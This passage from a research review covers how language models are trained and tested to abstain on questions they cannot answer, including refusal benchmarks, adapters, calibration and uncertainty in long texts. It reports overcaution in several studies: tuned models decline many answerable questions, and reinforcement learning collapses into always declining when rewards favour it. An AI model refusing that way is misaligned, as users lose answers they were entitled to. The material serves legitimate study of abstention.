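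In the other test, a small classifier used the model's activations to determine when to decline. On RepLiQA, the system gave a correct answer or a justified refusal 64% of the time with a classifier trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 61% with one trained on MuSiQue-Curated. Training the classifier on all three datasets other than RepLiQA raised the rate to 69%, although that classifier may also have had more examples. A direction computed from the same three datasets reached 72%. More varied data seems to help, but these tests are too small to show how much of the loss it could recover.

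Zhou and colleagues measured transfer after training all of a model's weights on TimeQA. TimeQA's answers depend on dates in a supplied document, so the dataset does not test facts that changed after the model's training. The table shows how many SQuAD 2.0 questions the models declined after training on TimeQA's easier set.

| Model | Training | Unanswerable questions declined, out of 1,531 | Answerable questions declined |
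|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| | Fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 193 | 19 |
| | Fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased the 7B model's justified refusals on SQuAD 2.0, which also supplies a passage with each question. The benefit was much smaller on HellaSwag, where justified refusals rose from 7 to 33 out of 240 and needless ones from 44 to 134. On TimeQA's easier questions, reinforcement learning taught the 1.5B model to decline better than fine-tuning did, but on SQuAD 2.0 it almost eliminated the model's refusals.

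### Invented concepts as stand-ins for rare ones

Rare facts are especially hard to cover because a dataset builder has to find them and then establish that a particular model never learned them. Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid both steps in *PHANTOMBENCH* by inventing more than 60,000 terms and names. They create terms by blending parts of existing words. For example, they combine "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replace "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They create names by attaching a distinctive word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They discard anything that appears in a collection of web pages, books and articles with over 2 trillion tokens.

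Any description of a concept that does not exist counts as made up, so the benchmark needs no reference answers and no separate labels for each model.

Results varied widely across six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B gave made-up replies to 7% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B to 73%. On average, the models failed more often when asked what a concept meant (33% of questions) than when asked whether it existed (16%). Asking for the meaning implies that the concept exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

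Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones when testing how models behave. But the models that declined most often on invented concepts also tended to decline more on real ones, so a good score may partly reflect general caution. This matters even more for training, because a model trained to reject invented names might learn to reject every unfamiliar name, including rare ones it knows something about. Jung and Gonen compare existing models, so their results do not show whether tuning on invented concepts would help with rare facts.

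### Facts newer than the model

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses dates to separate what a model could know from what it could not. The questions are about Minecraft, a video game that regularly gains new items. The models could search 2,642 pages of the game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. The researchers took 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages created later, up to September 2026. The 300 newer questions have answers, but these are not in the searchable pages and probably not in the models' training data. The researchers can move the cutoff date forward to test later models.

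One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and therefore provided zero points, and Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention, because a model cannot infer from old pages that an item still does not exist.

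The researchers tested 27 models, most of them open or among the cheaper commercial ones. Without documents, the models correctly abstained on an average of 17% of the newer questions. With five retrieved passages, this rose to 56%. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstention fell to 46%, while accuracy on the older questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature. After further searching, it treated the Sulfur Cube and the Magma Cube as the same creature and described the Magma Cube.

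The prompt did not mention that the game might contain items newer than the documents. Adding this would be an obvious and easy fix, but Thakur and colleagues did not test it.

They tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The attempt rates for the two original models are approximations derived from published accuracy figures.

| Model | Newer questions: correctly declined | Older questions: attempted |
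|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 76% | 76% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 88% | 73% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 96% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 90% | 43% |

Trust-Align uses preference optimisation to teach models to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. It is unclear from either description whether the training changed all the weights or only an adapter, so these results concern training to decline in general.

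Most of Abstain-R1's improvement came from its prompt. The prompt alone raised the original model's refusal rate on the newer questions by 40 percentage points, and training added another 12.

The Trust-Align models declined more than half of the questions they should have answered. The benchmark, unlike their training, also accepts answers from memory, but this explains little of the problem because the right passage was among the five retrieved for 91% of the older questions. The original 7B model scored 52% on the questions that its tuned version declined. By subtraction, it scored about 65% on the questions that the tuned version still attempted, and the tuned version scored 57% on those. Training therefore taught the model to decline harder questions to some extent, but it also made the model withhold many good answers.

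A prompt can cause similar over-abstention. Thakur and colleagues gave six open models a single passage and told them to answer from it alone. The models declined 93% to 99% of the newer questions, but also 33% to 78% of the older ones. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of the older questions. The single passage was the right one for only 46% of the older questions, so a model that followed the stricter prompt had to decline many of them.

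### Training with irrelevant documents

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* reports that when every retrieved passage was irrelevant, models of about 7 billion parameters often refused questions they could answer correctly without any documents.

Their confidence also became less accurate. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share agreeing with the most common answer as a confidence score. They measured its quality with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81. On English questions, the Brier score was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones.

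R-Tuning increased the needless refusals. In-context fine-tuning reduced them by including both relevant and irrelevant passages in the training prompts. The choice of training examples can therefore at least partly repair this weakness, but better refusals did not always come with better calibration or higher accuracy.

### Cues in the wording

Dataset builders often make unanswerable questions by editing answerable ones, and the edits may leave traces. A tuned model can learn to recognise these traces and do well on a test made the same way.

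Luo and colleagues found signs of this in one of their own experiments, which asked a model to choose the likelier explanation for two observations. They made some items unanswerable by replacing both observations with unrelated text. In an early layer, a direction computed from such items already separated them from the originals with an AUROC of 0.905. They consider this layer too early for the model to have judged whether the information was sufficient, so the direction was probably detecting the replaced text.

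They then applied a direction from this experiment to RepLiQA. The direction's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1 when they replaced the whole document with an unrelated one, but fell to between 0.56 and 0.68 when they deleted only the sentence containing the answer. A system that passes the easier test may fail when a user supplies a relevant document that lacks one fact. Avoiding training does not eliminate the problem, since these results came from the fixed direction, which had transferred better than the adapters in the main comparison.

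To keep out cues to a question's age, DeclineCraft excludes questions containing month names, years, or words such as "new" or "recently". With all words from the wiki's page titles also removed, a simple classifier trained to tell newer questions from older ones had an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance. On the full text it reached 0.80, because the names of new items identify the newer questions. Removing those names would change what the questions ask, so a model tuned on such data could learn a list of names instead of checking the evidence.

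PhantomBench has a similar weakness. Two people rated its invented terms about as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but rated its invented names less specific than real names. Some of the invented names are also oddly phrased, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital".

### The share of unanswerable questions

Changing the mix of questions can push a model from one extreme to the other. Reinforcement learning on TimeQA's easier set did not teach a model to abstain when only 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model declined to answer any question.

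Their reward of 1 point for a justified refusal and up to 2 for a correct answer is a likely explanation. With half of the questions unanswerable, a model that always declines averages 0.5 points per question. A model that always answers averages at most 0.5 × 2 × a = a points, where a is its accuracy on the answerable questions. If a is below 0.5, a model that can't tell the two groups apart therefore earns more by always declining.

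In the most one-sided case, the *C-ΔΘ* adapters, trained only on refusals, came to refuse harmless requests too.

Examples in a prompt can cause a milder version of the problem. When Zhou and colleagues gave a 1.5B model only negative examples, presumably of questions it should decline, it declined more of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. An operator can fix this by changing the examples, without the retraining a tuned model would need.

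A test with a higher share of unanswerable questions than real use can also make a system look more useful than it will be. Suppose a system correctly classifies 80% of answerable questions and 80% of unanswerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, 80% of its refusals are justified. If 5 in 100 are unanswerable, it correctly declines 4 of them and needlessly declines 19 of the other 95, so only 17% of its refusals are justified. An operator who expects few unanswerable questions would need a stricter threshold for declining, set using a representative sample of questions.

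### Prompting and adapters compared

| Limitation | Effect of prompting | Effect of adapters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labelled questions | Needs no labels, except to check the prompt | Largely repaired with 1,000 to 2,000 labels | Kapoor and colleagues; Luo and colleagues |
| No refusals in the training data | Can invite refusals, but models respond very differently | Largely repaired on familiar kinds of question if the developer adds refusals | Madhusudhan and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
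| Narrow coverage | Accuracy ranged from 54% to 87% across four datasets | Not repaired: average accuracy was 91% on the training dataset and 69% on others | Luo and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Rare facts | Asking whether a concept exists produced fewer inventions than asking what it means | Not tested on invented concepts | Jung and Gonen |
| Facts newer than the model | Retrieved passages raised correct refusals from 17% to 56%; more searching lowered them to 46% | No test specific to adapters; two models trained to decline attempted only about 43% of the questions they should have answered | Thakur and colleagues |
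| Irrelevant documents | Needless refusals increased | No test specific to adapters; R-Tuning made needless refusals worse, and training with mixed passages reduced them | *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* |
| Cues in the wording | Can inflate test scores | Not repaired, and training may teach the cue; the direct evidence comes from a fixed direction | Luo and colleagues |
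| One-sided mix of questions | Examples shift refusals of both kinds, but are easy to change | Not repaired: training only on refusals spread them to harmless requests | Zhou and colleagues; *C-ΔΘ* |

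## Why question answering dominates, and what is known outside it

Nearly every experiment so far has used questions with short reference answers. Zhang and colleagues tested abstention only on factual questions. Sato and colleagues told their model to answer briefly, even though each question required it to combine several facts. The 20 datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues assembled cover far more subjects, but they too consist of questions. Researchers use short reference answers largely because they make replies easy to label and score. Labelling and scoring are harder when the model writes a biography, a program or one turn of a conversation.

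### One question from label to score

If the reference answer to a question about the minor footballer's birthplace is Braga, a program can label the question by looking for "Braga" in ten sampled replies. Labelling thousands of questions this way takes only computing time. The method relies on short replies, because a long one might mention Braga as a club the footballer played for and still give the wrong birthplace.

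If a question is labelled "unknown", the training target becomes "I don't know". There is only one answer to withhold, so the first token of the reply can determine whether the model answers or abstains.

The scoring program checks whether the tuned model declines. An and Xu judge a refusal by whether the initial model had answered the question correctly, so each reply falls into a single cell of the outcome table.

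Researchers had already built TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test whether systems could answer questions, so others could reuse these datasets to study abstention by computing new labels.

### A biography of ten claims

Now suppose a user asks for the footballer's biography. The model's text contains ten claims, of which it knows seven and makes up three.

| Reply | True claims | False claims | Reader learns which facts are missing |
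|---|---|---|---|
| Write everything | 7 | 3 | No |
| Decline the request | 0 | 0 | No |
| Delete the doubtful claims | 7 | 0 | No |
| Mark the doubtful claims | 7 | 0 | Yes |

A model that makes one decision per request is limited to the first two rows, so it either states the three false claims or omits the seven true ones. The other two rows require a separate decision for each claim.

Labelling whole replies as known or unknown stops working for long texts. If one false claim makes a reply wrong, a biography with a single error counts as unknown, and longer texts are more likely to contain an error. A model that gets 95% of its claims right would write 50 claims without an error only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), assuming that errors are independent. Refusal-aware tuning on such labels would teach the model to decline almost every request for a long text.

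Automatic scoring can also misclassify a partly uncertain reply. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), which tests models on long documents, counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, and discards the evidence it cites. That is reasonable for a single question, but the biography with three marked gaps would count as a refusal despite its seven true claims. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring partial abstention as a weighted sum of the answers and refusals in a reply. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) instead grades correctness on a scale, for example from 0 to 5. A grade of 3 or 4 would describe the biography better than "wrong", but it would not show a reader which claims to distrust.

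### Why the probability of a text is a poor guide

A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. A text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about two in ten billion, however accurate it is.

Averaging over the tokens removes the effect of length but hides errors. Suppose a 100-token text contains a made-up date whose four tokens each have a probability of 0.3, while the other 96 each have a probability of 0.9. The geometric mean is 0.86, compared with 0.90 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Slightly unusual wording throughout the text could lower the mean by more than that.

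A token's probability may also be low for reasons unrelated to doubt about facts. After the footballer's name, the model could continue with a birthplace, a first club or a family, all of which could be true. The probability is divided among them because the request does not specify which should come next. A short question rules out most of these alternatives.

Scoring each claim separately is better, but the choice of score still matters. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, found that asking a model to state its confidence in each claim worked better than P(True) or scores based on token probabilities. In Moon's experiments on short questions, P(True) ranked answers best in three of four small models. The two studies used different models and tasks. Goren and colleagues showed the model all its claims at once, which may have helped it compare them.

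### Marking doubtful claims with an adapter

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to point out what they were unsure of when writing biographies and other long factual replies. GPT-4o split each of a model's original replies into individual claims and checked them against retrieved passages. It then rewrote some of the false claims as admissions, such as "I am not sure when she was born", and assembled a new training text. A second stage used DPO to train the model to prefer these texts to the original replies, and to prefer the originals to texts that expressed doubt about true claims and stated false ones confidently.

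They trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on the query and value matrices only. Training Mistral 7B took about 39,000 texts and 24,000 preference pairs, far more than the roughly thousand graded answers that Kapoor and colleagues' adapters needed. On biographies, the share of Mistral's stated claims that were true rose from 39% to 65%, compared with 44% when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 52% to 71%, compared with 61% for the best of four prompting methods.

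The table shows the average number of claims per text for Mistral.

| Test | Version | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 17.7 | 27.9 | none |
| | Trained | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact (38 subjects) | Original | 28.4 | 4.6 | none |
| | Trained | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu (topics from chatbot logs) | Original | 20.8 | 8.3 | none |
| | Trained | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

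In the biographies, the number of false claims fell by 21, but the trained model made only about six admissions, so most of the false claims were dropped without one. The model probably learned this from its training texts, in which Yang and colleagues capped admissions at 20% of the claims to keep the texts readable and left out the remaining false claims. In the invented biography, seven true claims allow at most 1.75 admissions, so at least one of the three gaps would be omitted without an admission.

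The trade-off was worse on LongFact, where 86% of the original model's claims were already true. Training removed 6.6 true claims per text and only 2.5 false ones. Human raters still found the trained model's texts more helpful than the original model's when the cap was 20%. A cap of 60% made them less helpful and less fluent.

Yang and colleagues compared their adapters with P(True) and semantic entropy, which also did much worse on biographies. The comparison was uneven because those methods could mark only the least certain 10% of claims, while about a quarter of the trained model's claims were admissions.

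### Does training on short answers carry over?

The same group then tested whether a model that flags unknown facts in short answers also flags them in long ones. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 4,000 requests for long texts with more than 20,000 short questions on the same facts. Each request lists what the text must cover, such as a film's director, release date and running time. A fact counts as unknown if the model is asked the short question five times and gets it wrong every time.

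When told to express uncertainty, each of the ten models in the first test did so for fewer than 10% of the facts it did not know, in both formats. GPT-4's rate was 6% in long texts and 3% in short answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, and the training results for Llama 3 8B are more useful.

| Method | Unknown facts marked uncertain: long / short | Known facts stated correctly: long / short | Facts handled correctly: long / short |
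|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1% / 2% | 82% / 89% | 51% / 56% |
| Instruction with paired examples | 11% / 92% | 76% / 14% | 51% / 44% |
| Training on short answers | 13% / 39% | 74% / 80% | 51% / 64% |
| Training on long answers | 41% / 71% | 58% / 61% | 51% / 65% |

Training on long texts carried over well to short answers, but training on short answers carried over poorly to long texts, where the model still stated most of the unknown facts as if it knew them. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The two training sets had the same number of examples, but a long example can contain several admissions of not knowing, so the model may also have learned more from each one.

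The last column shows that in long texts, the share of facts the model handled correctly barely changed, because it admitted ignorance of more unknown facts but lost nearly as many known ones. Training on a mixture of 70% long and 30% short examples did slightly better, at 54%. The paired examples in the prompt made the model doubt almost everything in one format and hardly anything in the other, so a result on short answers can reveal little about long ones.

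### Vaguer claims and stated probabilities

Goren and colleagues use only prompts to make doubtful claims less specific, as an alternative to marking or deleting them. The model writes a text, splits it into claims and gives a confidence level for each. For every claim below a threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, for instance from "born on 14 March 1951" to "born in 1951" to "born in the 1950s". A program keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

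Coverage can no longer be a count of answers, so they measure how much information the text retains. A claim about a person is informative if it fits few people:

information = 1 − ln(number of people it fits) / ln(number of all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the first claim keeps none.

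The tests covered GPT-5.2 and four open models. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, the method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The improvement over letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely was only 7% to 8%. A program has to apply the threshold, because putting it directly into a single prompt did not produce a useful trade-off between risk and coverage, much as in Moon's experiments.

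The measure suits facts about people and things that can be counted in a database. Goren and colleagues say that summaries and medical or legal writing need their own definitions of risk and coverage. A vaguer claim can also be useless. For example, a patient who needs to know a dose gains little from reading that the drug "comes in tablets".

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the specific claims and had the model attach probabilities to them. They first sampled several paragraphs on a subject from Llama 2 7B. A larger model summarised these paragraphs, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. They then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries. Reinforcement learning then improved the stated confidences.

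The reward came from question answering. The researchers turned a TriviaQA question into a request for a paragraph and trained a small reader model to estimate the answer from that paragraph alone. The writing model's reward was essentially the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. If the paragraph leads the reader to give the correct answer a probability of 60%, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. If it confidently supports a wrong answer and leaves 5% for the correct one, the reward is ln 0.05 = −3.0. The writing model can therefore lose less by admitting doubt, even though refusing earns no separate reward.

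With both human and simulated readers, the resulting model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate or more accurate. The benefit also appeared when the model wrote biographies of 500 people, a task it had not been trained on. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy in the biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

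### Summaries of things the documents do not mention

A summary has a source text, so a model could in principle check every statement against it. *From Single to Multi* (2024) tested this by asking five models to summarise what a set of news articles or conversations contained about a subtopic that none of them discussed. The prompt told them to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. On average, Llama 3.1 70B gave that reply to 71% of the news requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave it to only 21% of the conversation requests. The models declined less often as the number of documents grew. All five models are now old, and the experiment used only prompting, not tuning.

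This test resembles an unanswerable question about a supplied passage, since one fixed phrase is the right reply to the whole request. Errors in an ordinary summary are harder to define. The researchers inspected more than 700 summary points by hand and found that few of the errors were outright inventions. Most were true but uninformative, or were unrelated to the requested subtopic. The labels "known" and "unknown" do not describe such errors, and admitting uncertainty would not fix them.

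Researchers also use question answering to score complete summaries. *LongSumEval* (2026) has a model answer questions about the source from the summary alone, and reply "UNANSWERABLE" where the summary lacks the information. This reply marks an omission from the summary, not a refusal by the model that wrote it. To find contradictions, *LongSumEval* asks questions about the summary's claims and compares answers based on the summary with answers based on the source.

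### Code and requests with missing requirements

According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), code models wrote code without asking for clarification in response to more than 63% of ambiguous requests.

The survey describes ClarifyGPT, a prompting method that generates several programs for the same request and checks whether they behave consistently. If a user asks for a sorted list without giving the order, some programs may sort upwards and others downwards. When the programs differ, the method has the model ask a clarifying question. ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's score from 71% to 81% on MBPP-sanitized, a set of short programming problems. Some of the gain must come from the answers, which supply information that the request lacked. Like labels based on entropy, the check can miss an unclear request if every program makes the same wrong assumption.

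Tests can grade a finished program automatically, much as a reference answer can grade a factual answer. Grading a clarifying question is harder, because a good one must ask for information that matters and that the user has not already given. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) simplifies the model's choice with a system prompt that allows only code or one clarifying question in each turn. The model therefore makes a single decision per turn, although it can ask several questions over the conversation. The benchmark evaluates existing models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tuning them.

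Recognising missing information is also a problem for agents that carry out long tasks. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which coding agents had to recognise that a bug report lacked crucial context. It notes that most such tests concern a single function or a repair to existing code, and extends clarification to agents that build a whole project from scratch, where a missing requirement may affect the architecture, the public interfaces and the choice of software to build on.

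When a missing fact affects only part of a task, an agent should stop on that part and continue with the rest. For example, an agent that does not know which payment service a shop uses can still build the product catalogue, but it should ask before writing the checkout. An evaluator would have to know which parts depend on the missing fact and how much work a wrong guess would waste, and a count of refusals measures neither.

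### Conversations that reveal a problem in parts

Users often explain what they want over several messages. Wen and colleagues note that earlier turns can change whether a later question is answerable, but that existing tests mostly use isolated questions or simple context. Models tend to answer too early and then build on their own wrong guesses.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, used reinforcement learning to reward both accuracy and abstention. They split maths and programming problems into parts and revealed one part per turn. In most training conversations, the model received every part and earned 1 point for a correct final answer. In the others, the researchers withheld some parts, and the model earned 1 point for replying "Abstain". Training started with problems split into two parts and progressed to five as the model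 improved.

Their main measure is accuracy when a problem arrives in parts, divided by accuracy when all of it arrives at once. For Qwen3 8B, this ratio rose from 62.6% to 75.1% on average across four kinds of task. The share of unsolvable conversations in which the model recognised that it could not yet answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Accuracy on complete problems hardly changed, so the ratio rose because the model handled conversations better. Training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies instead raised recognition to only 49% and did not improve the ratio.

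Two of the four kinds of task, database queries and actions, were absent from the training data. Recognition of missing information rose from about 31% to 70% on database queries and from 35% to 70% on actions. Accuracy on actions given in parts rose by only 4 points, to 52%, so learning to wait did not by itself make the model much better at carrying out actions.

The balance between the two rewards was delicate, as this test on Qwen3 1.7B shows.

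| Training conversations with parts withheld | Accuracy in parts ÷ accuracy at once | Recognised missing information |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59% | 23% |
| 0% | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 72% | 68% |
| 30% | 63% | 73% |
| 50% | 27% | 93% |

The collapse at 50% resembles the one Zhou and colleagues saw on TimeQA and probably has the same cause. A model that cannot tell which conversations are incomplete does at least as well by always abstaining.

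During training, the model received the next part regardless of its reply. It learned to wait, but nothing rewarded it for asking for the missing part, which a real user might never think to supply. The paper mentions no adapter. Its learning rate of 0.0001 is a hundred times TruthRL's and more typical of LoRA than of training all the weights, but this is only weak evidence that it used LoRA.

### What the question format still provides

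LoGU is the clearest example here of a low-rank adapter that works on tasks other than short answers. Several of the other studies used only prompts, and most of them still relied on questions or other checkable answers for scoring.

| Study | Method | How it scores replies |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, LoGU | LoRA adapters, compared with prompts | Checks claims against passages; turns admissions into short questions |
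| Yang and colleagues, UNCLE | Prompts, and fine-tuning followed by DPO | Gives every fact its own short question and answer |
| Band and colleagues | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Has a reader answer questions from the text; checks claims in biographies |
| Goren and colleagues | Prompts | Checks claims against Wikipedia |
| *From Single to Multi* | Prompts | Looks for one fixed phrase when the topic is absent |
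| Li and colleagues, multi-turn training | Reinforcement learning | Checks final answers; GPT-4o judges abstention |

This reliance is partly a strength. In LoGU, an admission such as "I am not sure when she was born" counts as justified only if the model gets the birth date wrong when asked directly. Without that question, an evaluator could not tell real ignorance from habitual caution. Questions also make systems easier to compare than long texts do. Evaluators can compare two systems on the same 1,000 questions at the same coverage, whereas two biographies of the same person may contain different facts, and the claims within one biography are not independent tests.

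Many real uses of language models consist of answering questions. Someone who asks a search assistant for a train time or a tax deadline wants one fact, and a refusal withholds only that fact. The results on short answers apply fairly directly to such uses, provided that the questions resemble the ones in training.

For longer replies, the kind of text a model is trained to write seems to matter more than the source of its reward. Band and colleagues took their reward from TriviaQA questions but had the model write paragraphs, and its calibration carried over to biographies. In UNCLE, training on short replies barely carried over to long ones. The two studies used different models and measures, so this reading is tentative. A developer who wants an adapter for report writing would still do well to train it on reports and keep the short questions for checking what the model knows.
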